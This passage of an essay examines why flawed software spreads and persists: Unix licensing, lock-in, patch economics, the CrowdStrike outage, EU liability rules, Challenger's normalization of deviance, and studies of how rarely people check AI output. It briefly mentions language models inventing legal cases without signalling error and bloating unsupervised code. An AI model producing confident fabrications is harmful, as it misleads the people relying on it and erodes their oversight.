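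*What "Worse is Better vs The Right Thing" is really about (2012)* accepts that worse products win but denies that simplicity is the reason. Its main example is x86, the processor family that came to dominate personal computers. Efficient x86 chips are notoriously complicated, while several rivals were cleaner and easier to build. Bob Colwell, chief architect of one of Intel's x86 chips, explained that x86 sold in enormous numbers because it could run the software people already had, and that the volume kept costs down. The essay's other example is Netscape, an early web browser. Zawinski, who had joined the company from Lucid, recalled that much of the browser's code wasn't very good because the team had to finish in six months, before somebody else did.

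On this view, which product succeeds depends on economic pressures, which can favour simplicity, compatibility or merely being early. This account fits more of the history than Gabriel's, but it predicts less, because almost any flawed product that sells will turn out to have had some economic advantage.

### Cheap licences

Unix had an economic advantage unrelated to its design, because universities could get it for almost nothing. Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices* describes a licence issued to a Dutch university in December 1974, with a $150 fee and no royalties. Organisations other than universities paid $20,000, according to a 1975 document quoted in *Any more details about this?*, a post on a Unix history mailing list.

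*Two Bits*, Kelty's (2008) history of free software, attributes the low fees partly to regulation. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, was a telephone monopoly, and the government did not allow it to enter the software market. But regulation doesn't fully explain the policy. Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix with Ken Thompson, pointed out in *AT&T and Unix* that AT&T didn't "have to" offer educational licences, and that it had sold commercial ones for years before its break-up.

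The licence usually came with the source code, the human-readable text of the program, so universities could repair Unix and adapt it to other machines. Users outside Bell Labs appear to have written a good share of the fixes on one tape, which circulated even though AT&T's lawyers kept delaying its release. Lecturers also taught from the code, and a generation of students learned what an operating system was by reading it. By 1975 Unix had a users' group, and it soon spread to Canada, Europe, Australia and Japan.

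The effects of Unix's price and its design are hard to separate. Thompson and Ritchie started with discarded equipment and no budget, and Kelty thinks this pushed them towards a small core with simple tools around it. Universities could afford to try Unix because the licence was cheap, and they could move it to new machines because the code was simple and came with the tape. A cheap licence alone would hardly have got Unix from the PDP-11 to the VAX and on to Sun's workstations, and an equally portable system at $20,000 a copy might have stayed in a few laboratories.

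Kelty adds a fact that Gabriel leaves out: the operating systems that came with the machines universities bought were complex, badly documented and buggy, and Unix appealed to people because it worked. Early Unix may have been more reliable than those systems, which is a strong reason not to use it as proof that buggy software beats sound software.

### Lock-in

Licences and hardware may explain how Unix got started, but a product can also stay ahead because it is already ahead, which economists call lock-in. Lock-in can arise from network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. For example, an operating system with many users attracts more programs, which attract more users.

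*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that early chance events can lock an economy into a technology that isn't necessarily the most efficient. In a small example with invented numbers, people arrive one at a time and choose between systems A and B. Half value A 12 points more than B, and half value B 8 points more than A, so A is better on average. But each existing user of a system makes it worth one point more to the next person.

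At first everyone picks their favourite, and the lead moves back and forth at random. Once A is more than 8 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B gets no more users. The same happens to A once B is more than 12 ahead. So A wins if it reaches a lead of 9 before B reaches a lead of 13, which has a probability of 13/22, or about 59%. B, which is worse on average, wins the other 41% of the time, even though no user has made a mistake.

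Gabriel uses gambler's ruin, a closely related piece of mathematics, to explain why the Macintosh had only 10% to 15% of the personal computer market in the mid-1990s. If two players bet pennies on a fair coin until one of them has everything, a player who starts with 80% of the pennies will win 80% of the time. Microsoft's operating system, DOS, had a similar head start because IBM sold it and Microsoft licensed it to the makers of compatible machines. Gabriel considers the Macintosh clearly superior, but he also blames Apple for waiting until 1995 to license its technology.

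The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of lock-in. Hardly anyone switched to the rival Dvorak layout, although David (1985) noted in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that Dvorak typists had long held most of the world's speed records. He also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, according to which retraining a group of typists would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The QWERTY example is weaker than it sounds. *The Fable of the Keys*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, reviews the typing experiments and the history of competing keyboards, and finds virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Three studies it cites found Dvorak faster, but only by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. A company might reasonably decide that such a gain isn't worth retraining everyone. If so, QWERTY has survived because it is good enough and switching is expensive. That is still a form of lock-in, but it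 wastes far less than the Navy figures suggest.

Lock-in is a more convincing explanation of why software stays in use than of why it first spreads. Paszke and colleagues describe a fairly clear case in AI research. Other languages had good neural network software, but Python had so many useful packages and users that from 2014 most new toolkits adopted a Python interface. Lock-in also relaxes Gabriel's condition that the product be basically good. A product may have to be good enough by itself to satisfy its first users, but later users may tolerate more faults because so much else already works with it. This gives a company a reason to release early, even when waiting would produce a better product.

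### Language models as "worse is better"

*AI is Worse Is Better*, an essay from about early 2025, applies the thesis to language models. It cites a Wired survey in which nearly 75% of 730 software engineers used such models at least weekly. It also lists complaints about the code the models wrote, including a 2024 Google report that AI was hurting the stability of software releases. It concludes that the complaints hardly matter, even if valid, because half the right thing is available to anyone for $20 a month, so it will spread and then improve. The essay predicts the same in medicine and law. A doctor's advice is better than a chatbot's, but many people can't get or afford a doctor, and for them the chatbot may be the least bad option.

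Easy access to language models fits Gabriel's mechanism well. Nobody has to port a model to a slow laptop, because it runs in a data centre and the laptop needs only a browser. Models have also improved greatly since people began using them, as the thesis would predict. But chatbots are less like Unix in other respects. A chatbot has a very simple interface and an enormous implementation that few companies can afford to build, which is almost the reverse of the New Jersey approach.

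Language models also have different faults from Unix. Unix left out features, and when a system call failed, it returned an error code that a careful programmer could check. A language model will attempt almost anything, and when it invents a legal case, it returns no error code. The thesis explains why people accept missing features and extra work, but it is much less useful for explaining why they would accept errors that look like correct answers. Evidence that people tolerate those errors has to come from the use of AI itself.

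Language models may also make the programmers who use them care less about simplicity. The engineer Bryan Cantrill, quoted in Willison (2026), says that people keep software simple partly because their time is limited and they don't want to deal with clumsy code later. Extra work is no burden to a model, so without supervision it will make systems larger without making them better. Such software could still spread quickly because it is cheap to produce, but it would lack the small size and easy maintenance that Gabriel thought made Unix survive.

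The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2025), compares generative AI to early personal computers and web browsers. Early personal computers couldn't run a bank, and early browsers couldn't run graphics software. Both succeeded by doing something else, and took over some of the old jobs perhaps 20 years later. On this account, which doesn't depend on the technology being simple, the first users of an error-prone technology are often people with a new use for it, so its failures at the old job don't put them off. Evans was unsure what the new use would be for generative AI, and asked where its error rate might even be an advantage.

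## Selling software first and fixing it later

Gabriel's simple program spreads first and improves afterwards, so its maker needs a way to improve copies that people already have. Software companies do this by sending out corrections, called patches. A fault that a company can patch later is a weaker reason to delay a release, so companies routinely ship software with faults they know about.

### Why patching favours early release

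*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. If the company waits, it can remove more bugs, but customers have to do without the program for longer. The outcome depends mostly on what repairs cost. A patch for a million users costs about the same as a patch for a thousand, so a company with a large market can spread that cost over more copies. This gives it a reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and to patch more. The two decisions also reinforce each other, since a company that has invested in patching can release sooner.

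Suppose a program is worth $10 a month to each user when it works properly, and its 100 bugs together cost each user $5 a month. Its maker can release it now and fix the bugs over the next six months, or spend those six months fixing them first. Early release gives each user six months of a program worth $5 a month, a gain of $30. But fixing the bugs after release costs the company $1.5 million more, because it has to help the customers who run into them and test each patch on many kinds of machine. With a million users, the gain is $30 million, which exceeds the extra cost by $28.5 million. With 10,000 users, the gain is only $300,000, which falls $1.2 million short. Early release breaks even at 50,000 users, although the bugs bother each user just as much in a small market as in a large one.

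The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* contrasts software with physical goods, whose quality does not depend on market size. If each copy of the program in the example needed a $40 visit from a technician, early release would lose $10 per user, regardless of the number of users. At comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods would, but invests more in support afterwards.

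The model implies that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The reason is again the size of the market, because a monopolist keeps its price high and sells fewer copies than would be best. In the example, suppose that 60,000 people would benefit from the program but only 30,000 will pay the monopolist's price. Releasing early to all 60,000 would gain $1.8 million, more than the extra $1.5 million in repairs. With 30,000 buyers, early release gains only $900,000, so the monopolist waits.

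Arora and his co-authors also modelled two competing companies. The company whose product offers customers more value always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product starts out with more bugs, but customers can use it sooner, and the company spends more on patching it. In this model, at least, people who buy the buggier product are not making a mistake.

There is some evidence that competition affects how quickly companies patch their software. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examined flaws that several companies' products had in common and measured how long each company took to issue a patch. The time depended on how many direct rivals and how many companies in other markets shared the flaw. The study did not test whether companies release software too early.

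Early release can do more harm than good overall if the bugs also hurt people who don't use the program, as when an infected computer attacks other people's. If the bugs in the example cost outsiders another $6 a month for each copy in use, early release to a million users would cost those outsiders $36 million, more than the $28.5 million it gains everyone else. The company would still release early unless somebody made it pay for that harm, and a larger market would increase the damage.

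### Choosing which bugs to ship

Towards the end of a project, software teams usually triage their open bugs, deciding which ones to fix before release. Eric Sink, a founder of the software company SourceGear, wrote in 2006 that this decision depends on four questions: how bad the bug is when it happens, how often it happens, how much work the fix would take, and how likely the fix is to break something else. A team may therefore knowingly ship a fairly serious bug if it is rare and fixing it a week before release would risk breaking something else.

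Leaving a known fault in place can be good for users as well as for the budget. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM found that about a third of the faults he studied would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running time. If a program with such a fault runs constantly on a million machines, the fault will cause about 200 failures a year. A fix with a 1% chance of introducing a new fault that crashes each machine once a year would cause an average of 10,000 failures a year, so the team should leave the old fault alone.

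Engineers often measure software quality by defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code. Steve McConnell's programming manual *Code Complete* (2004) puts the industry average for delivered software at about 1 to 25. It also gives older figures for Microsoft's applications division, which found 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines during in-house testing and left about 0.5 in the released product. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would still go on sale with about 5,000 defects.

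Defect density is a poor guide to how often a program fails, which is what users experience. In February 2000, days before Windows 2000 went on sale, the press obtained a memo in which a Microsoft manager told his team that the system had more than 63,000 potential known defects. The count included programmers' notes to themselves and warnings from an automatic code checker, so the number of real bugs was lower. Windows 2000 later earned a reputation as one of Microsoft's more stable systems, so the memo would have been a poor reason not to buy it.

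Companies collect reports from users' machines to find out which bugs matter. When a program crashes, Windows can offer to send Microsoft a record of what the program was doing, and Microsoft groups the records that seem to have the same cause. In October 2002 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, told customers that about 20% of the bugs caused 80% of the errors, and that 1% of the bugs caused half of all errors. A company can therefore halve its failure rate by fixing the top 1%, even though nearly all of its bugs remain. Finding that 1% is also much cheaper after release, when millions of people are in effect testing the program, which is an advantage of early release not included in the example above.

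Crash reports only cover crashes, however. A program that adds up a column wrongly and carries on sends nothing to its maker.

### Getting patches onto people's machines

In 2001 Microsoft found a hole in its web server software and issued a patch, but too few people installed it, as Government Technology recounts. Less than a month later a worm called Code Red, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, was spreading through homes and companies and had reached the White House website. Tunay Tunca, who studied the problem, told the magazine that many users put off installing patches because they are often difficult to install. When a worm then spreads, users blame the software company, and its sales can suffer.

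Microsoft seems to have taken that danger seriously. In January 2002 Bill Gates told all the company's employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security. Microsoft stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while thousands of developers took training and searched the code for security flaws. In October 2003 it began issuing most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so that customers could set aside time to test and install them.

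This is fairly good evidence that customers can push even a dominant company towards reliability, but also that the push can come late. Windows had been on sale for more than 16 years when Gates wrote his memo, and the worms of 2001 had already done their damage. The monthly patch schedule also had a drawback, because attackers can learn from a patch where the hole was and exploit it against anyone who is slow to install the fix.

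Automatic updates solve much of this problem by removing the user's decision, but August, Dao and Kim point out that patches are not always stable and that some have crashed the machines that received them. Customers who install every patch at once therefore depend on the vendor's testing, and testing each patch themselves first would leave them exposed to attack for longer. August and colleagues model a market in which users pay for the right to control their own patching and get a different price if they give it up.

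### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 millions of customers' machines crashed because their owners had let the vendor, CrowdStrike, decide when to install updates. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches companies' computers for signs of attack. New attacks appear constantly, so CrowdStrike sends out new detection rules automatically and often. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July it sent an update to Windows machines. Latka's *CrowdStrike Revenue Grew 29% to $3.95B in Its Outage Year* describes it as a routine update with a logic error.

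CrowdStrike's investigation found that the new rules referred to 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it crashed, and because it runs in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. Earlier tests had not revealed the mismatch because the rules they used accepted any value for the 21st item. CrowdStrike also sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

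The company withdrew the update quickly, after 78 minutes. But many of the machines that had crashed kept crashing at startup, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the faulty file from each one by hand. Each repair therefore had its own cost, as it would for a physical product.

Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update had crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. They included machines in airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, which insures companies against computer outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's revenue for that financial year was $3.95 billion.

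Severe failures do not reliably drive customers away. CrowdStrike (2025) reported in June of the year after its outage that its gross retention was 97%, meaning it had kept 97% of the recurring revenue from its existing customers, excluding any extra purchases. The outage did slow the growth in customers' spending. Latka calculates that net retention, which includes extra purchases, fell from 119% to 112%, and that the new recurring revenue added in the year declined for the first time.

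Even that effect faded. In the quarter to July 2025, CrowdStrike added $221 million of recurring revenue, a record for a second quarter. A year later, it reported that recurring revenue had grown another 25%, to $5.84 billion, and that both retention rates had risen.

These figures come from the company itself, and they measure money, not satisfaction. Many customers were still under contract, and CrowdStrike offered them extra products to make up for the outage. Replacing a security program on thousands of computers is also expensive and risky. But two years is long enough for many contracts to expire, so contracts alone can't explain why customers stayed. They may reasonably have preferred one terrible day in many years to weaker protection against hackers, and expected CrowdStrike to be more careful from then on, though the stranded passengers had no say in that decision.

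### Who pays for the failures

Those hit by the outage bore most of the losses themselves, partly because of software licence terms. Software is typically licensed "as is", with no promise that it will suit the buyer's purpose. The licence usually excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and caps liability for other losses at roughly the price of the software. Such terms leave the loss with the buyer, the opposite of Akerlof's guarantee.

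In 1993 the building contractor Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a hospital. The program malfunctioned, and Mortenson later discovered that its bid was $1.95 million too low. Timberline had known about the bug for months. Its staff had written in an internal memo that the bug was probably not a major problem, because it appeared only under unusual conditions. The company had sent a newer version to some of the customers who had run into the bug, but Mortenson did not have it. In 2000 Washington state's Supreme Court upheld the licence, which limited Timberline's liability to the price of the program.

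Timberline's triage was not obviously unreasonable, since the bug was rare and most customers would never have encountered it. The disclaimer is also defensible. A company that sells a cheap program to thousands of people can't know that one of them will stake millions of dollars on its output, while the buyer knows the stakes and can check the total. If the company had to insure every buyer, the price would go up for everyone, including people who only wanted to estimate the cost of a garage. But this argument works only if buyers know roughly how likely a failure is, and Timberline knew more about that than Mortenson did.

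CrowdStrike relied on similar terms. When Delta threatened to sue, CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions of dollars. Delta sued anyway, with claims including gross negligence, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed much of the case to proceed. Disclaimers don't protect vendors completely, but a customer may need a large loss and several years in court to overcome one.

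#### The new European rules

The European Union is about to change this for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. The rules cover products first placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026, because the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

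Several parts of the directive bear directly on selling first and fixing later:

- A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if it still controls the software and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.
- A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That is no help to a company that shipped a defect it already knew about.
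- Contracts cannot limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

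The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. It excludes purely financial losses and property used only for business, so it would have given nothing to Delta or Mortenson. It also defines a defect as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect, so it still doesn't cover software that merely does its job badly, such as a word processor that mangles footnotes.

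Each EU country also has to write the directive into its own law. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by September. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Even where the law is in place, Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide which software faults justify compensation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

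While the directive deals with harm after it happens, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates patching itself, though only for security. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any security hole that attackers are actively exploiting and tell the affected users. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the hole, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The law firm Skadden's guide *Get Ready* (2026) explains that these duties apply no matter when a product was first released.

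The rest of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to deal with security holes for at least five years after release, or for as long as they expect people to use the product if that is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. If a product does not meet the act's security requirements, its maker must correct, withdraw or recall it. The act's annex, reproduced in Prighter's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, also requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

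That last requirement nearly bans one type of known defect, the security hole that an attacker could use, but it does not cover a formula that gives the wrong total. Neither European law stops companies from shipping ordinary bugs, and such a ban would be odd, since it would often mean no product at all. The laws make it more expensive to ship bugs that hurt people or let attackers in, and to stop issuing patches once a product no longer sells.

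### When fixing it later works

Selling first and fixing later depends on somebody noticing the fault reasonably soon. In the example of the program with 100 bugs, early release gained each user $30 because the company fixed the bugs within six months. If the company took another six months to find them, each user would lose $5 a month compared with the program they could have had by then, which would wipe out the $30 gain. Faults that stop a machine are easy to notice. Mortenson's program did show error messages, but the contractor still submitted the bid and learned only afterwards how much the mistake cost.

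A company can also notice a failure without understanding it. *Incentivizing Deep Fixes* distinguishes a deep fix, which corrects the root cause, from a shallow fix, which suppresses the symptom and leaves the cause to produce other bugs. A company under pressure to close complaints quickly may prefer a shallow fix, and its customers can't easily tell the difference.

The fix then has to reach the people who need it. Suppose a quarter of users in the example never install the patch and keep using the program for two more years after everyone else has it. They lose $120 each, or $30 averaged over all users, which again wipes out the gain. Automatic updates help, but *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of how patches for ten popular applications spread to real computers, warns that a machine can stay vulnerable even after the vendor has adopted them. The problem is smaller when the vendor runs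 the software on its own computers, as most chatbot companies do, because it can change the program for everyone at once, though it may not be able to remove a fault from an AI model as it would from ordinary software. Such a vendor also bears a larger share of the cost of defects, as *Patching the Cloud* points out, so it ought to care more about them.

But a patch cannot undo harm that has already happened. CrowdStrike could repair its update but could not restore 7,000 cancelled flights. Companies can tolerate this when the harm done before the fix is small, or at least small enough for somebody to pay for. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of the 100 bugs will cause $4 billion of damage before the company can fix it. That adds an expected loss of $40 million, so releasing early to a million users now loses $11.5 million overall. But if the company is worth only $100 million, its owners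 cannot lose more than that. Their expected loss from the same risk is about $1 million, and they still do far better by releasing early.

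## How users adapt to failures and when they stop checking

A patch can't restore work that a crash has already destroyed, so users learn to protect themselves. They save often, keep backups, restart a program that starts to malfunction, and avoid features that always freeze. These habits reduce the loss from each failure, so people can tolerate a higher failure rate.

How much protection is worthwhile depends on how often the product fails. Saving a document takes a little time, and a crash destroys whatever the user has done since the last save. In 1974 John Young worked out the best compromise for long calculations on large computers, and his formula works for a document too. The user loses least time overall when the interval between saves is about

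√(2 × time taken to save × average time between crashes)

If saving takes 5 seconds and the program crashes once in 40 hours, the user loses the least time by saving every 20 minutes. The average crash then destroys 10 minutes of work, and saving and redoing lost work together take about 30 seconds an hour. If the maker improves the program so that it crashes only once in 160 hours, the best interval rises to 40 minutes. The user then loses half as much time overall, but the average crash destroys 20 minutes of work, because a sensible person takes fewer precautions against a rarer failure.

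Users' habits can also hide failures from the maker. Someone who avoids a broken feature sends no crash reports about it and may never complain, so a program can seem reliable partly because its customers have learned which features not to use.

### Time lost to computer problems

*Determining Causes and Severity of End-User Frustration* (Ceaparu, Lazar and colleagues, 2004) estimated how much time people lose to computer problems. Fifty-nine students kept diaries while they used a computer for at least an hour, and observers did the same for another 52 people. On average, participants spent about half of their time at the computer fixing problems and recovering lost work, with group averages from 47% to 53%.

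Those figures are probably too high. The researchers told participants to report at least three frustrating experiences, which encouraged them to look for problems. One person reported losing 600 minutes to a dropped connection that lasted 20, because he counted all the time he had lost since his internet provider changed its service. Without the five people who reported the largest losses, the averages fall to between 38% and 44%.

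Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023), in *Frustration*, repeated the exercise with 234 people, who each logged their problems during one hour of ordinary computer use in 2021. Participants did not have to report any problems, and 37% reported none. The average loss was between 11% and 20% of the hour. The range is wide because some people reported losing more than the full hour. A smaller repeat by Hertzum (2010), also called *Frustration*, had found an average loss of 27% among 21 users. Computers have probably become less troublesome, but the studies are too different to show by how much.

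In the 2004 study, 74% of the problems had happened before, and users most often applied a fix they already knew. Only three of the 373 reports mentioned looking in a manual. In 2021, participants had met 84% of the problems before, counting only those for which they answered the question. They got past about three quarters of all the problems, often by waiting, repeating their steps or finding another way, and in 5% of cases by settling for a worse result. One man's mail program kept marking new messages as read before he had read them, so he learned to click on an old message each time.

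People expected these failures but still found them frustrating, with a median rating of 7 on a nine-point scale in both studies. In the later study, participants expected only 21% of the problems to change how they used the computer, again counting only problems with an answer. Continued use is therefore poor evidence that customers are satisfied.

Some users also blame themselves. One of Hertzum and Hornbæk's participants blamed a problem on not being very good with the software. In a 2001 survey of British workers that Ceaparu and colleagues cite, one in six said their computer problems were normally due to their own lack of knowledge. They may often have been right, but a customer who blames himself has less reason to complain or to buy from someone else.

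### Normalization of deviance

Getting used to a failure does little harm if the failure never gets worse. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a failure that did get worse. She examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

The cause was a leaking joint in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed the joints, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. But after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and each joint had a second ring as a backup. The engineers judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again.

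More erosion followed, and the engineers came to regard it as normal. In 1985 they found that gas had burned through one ring and damaged its backup. They explained that too, and flights continued. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the weather was too cold for the rings to seal properly. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

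Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. People come to accept repeated departures from a standard because nothing bad has followed yet. When a flight with an anomaly ends safely, that anomaly becomes the standard for judging the next one. In her account, the engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures and did serious analysis, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one. She rejects the popular story that managers knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule.

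The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected NASA's claim of a safety factor of three, which rested on gas having eroded only a third of a ring's radius. The designers had never meant the rings to erode, he argued, so erosion showed that something was wrong and gave no measure of safety.

#### Telling it apart from reasonable learning

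Users who have learned that a fault is minor can look exactly like users who have merely got used to a danger. IBM could sensibly leave its rarest software faults alone because it had good data on how often they occurred. Several kinds of evidence would show which has happened.

One test of whether people are learning from a fault is whether they understand it well enough to predict its limits. An engineer is learning if she writes down in advance how much erosion would make her halt flights, and halts them when she sees that much. If she finds a new explanation each time the damage exceeds the last prediction, she probably isn't learning.

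The record must also be long enough. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but a shuttle with a 12% chance of disaster on every flight would still complete 24 safe flights about once in 20 tries. And the record must include the times when nothing went wrong. Damaged rings had come back from both warm and cold launches, which made temperature look unimportant. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all 4 flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder.

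Finally, past uses are weak evidence of how a technology will perform in new conditions. The air temperature at Challenger's last launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any previous launch.

One weakness of the idea of normalized deviance is that people usually apply it after a disaster. Investigators seldom study the many anomalies that engineers accepted without anyone getting hurt, so nobody knows how often acceptance ends badly. But NASA did repeat the pattern. Before a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003, foam had come off during more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures.

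Someone who stops reading an AI system's summaries after 50 good ones could have learned that the system is reliable or just grown used to the risk. Fifty is a short record, and it is unclear how she knows that all 50 were good. NASA recovered the shuttle's boosters after each flight and took them apart, so its engineers at least saw the O-ring erosion. A reader who only skims the summaries will count every error she misses as a success. To learn whether they are accurate, she has to compare some of them with the original documents.

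### What it costs to check AI output

Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the work of checking AI output the "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). A writer usually knows when a draft is finished, but it is hard for someone checking a draft to know when to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If they find nothing, the time feels wasted, and if they find an error, somebody has to correct it and check again. Feigh cites research showing that the more work a correction needs, the less likely people are to make it.

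Feigh cites a randomised trial published in 2025, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial compared working with AI to working without it, so some or all of the delay could have come from writing prompts or waiting for answers rather than from checking the AI's work. Its 16 developers also used tools that are now well out of date. Feigh herself says that the research does not establish a universal verification "tax".

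Checking can take fairly little work, as it did for the professionals in OpenAI's GDPval study, but the amount can differ a lot between products that look equally good. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not have known that the first system needed about a third more reviewing.

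The person who saves time by using AI may not be the one who checks its output. A lawyer can use AI to produce a long brief in minutes and leave the judge's clerk to check whether the cited cases exist. *AI Debt* argues that organisations should therefore measure how AI affects the whole workflow, not just how much time its users save.

### How often people check

*'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) reported in October that barely any workers verify the information AI gives them. Other surveys suggest a more mixed picture. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Many of them may check most of the time, and it is sensible to skip checking an unimportant email.

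People skip checks on important work too. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey by the research company GWI in which 56% of British business leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Their companies suffered delays, customer complaints and, in about a quarter of cases, financial losses. One bad decision among hundreds was enough for a leader to be counted, so the 56% is not a failure rate. Still, 81% of the leaders used AI every day, so the bad decisions evidently hadn't deterred many of them.

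Some of these leaders use one AI system to check another. This is cheaper than employing a person, but the second system may make the same mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of people and AI models on nearly 4,000 questions relevant to overseeing AI. The correlation was 0.60 between two models' errors and 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. A person working independently would therefore be more likely than a second model to notice the first model's mistakes.

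People who see an AI's suggestions first do not work independently. The same researchers had groups of three people answer each question, with or without AI help. In one arrangement, the AI offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. On questions the AI got wrong on its own, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, because groups with help did better on questions the AI got right. Shi and colleagues warn that the comparison is observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. But a company that measured only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers had become much worse at catching the AI's errors.

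#### Confidence without scrutiny

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short programs with an AI coding agent. Some of the agent's programs were correct, some had a mistake that made the automatic tests fail, and some had a mistake that the tests missed. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee a correct program, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 mistakes that the tests missed. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

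Frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional ones. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the mistake, but some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

Repeated success seems to be one reason people stop checking. In separate interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The experiment suggests that such care may be short-lived. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes when the previous program had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the visible failure and the silent mistake. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, and participants as a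 group did no better after a visible failure than before one, so the result needs repeating.

Feedback may have a stronger effect. Halfway through the study, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had performed. The share of silent mistakes they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Trusting AI agents with more

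Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, and users can turn these requests off. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They may have replaced tedious approvals with a better form of checking. But interrupting works only if the user is watching and notices the problem before the agent does something irreversible.

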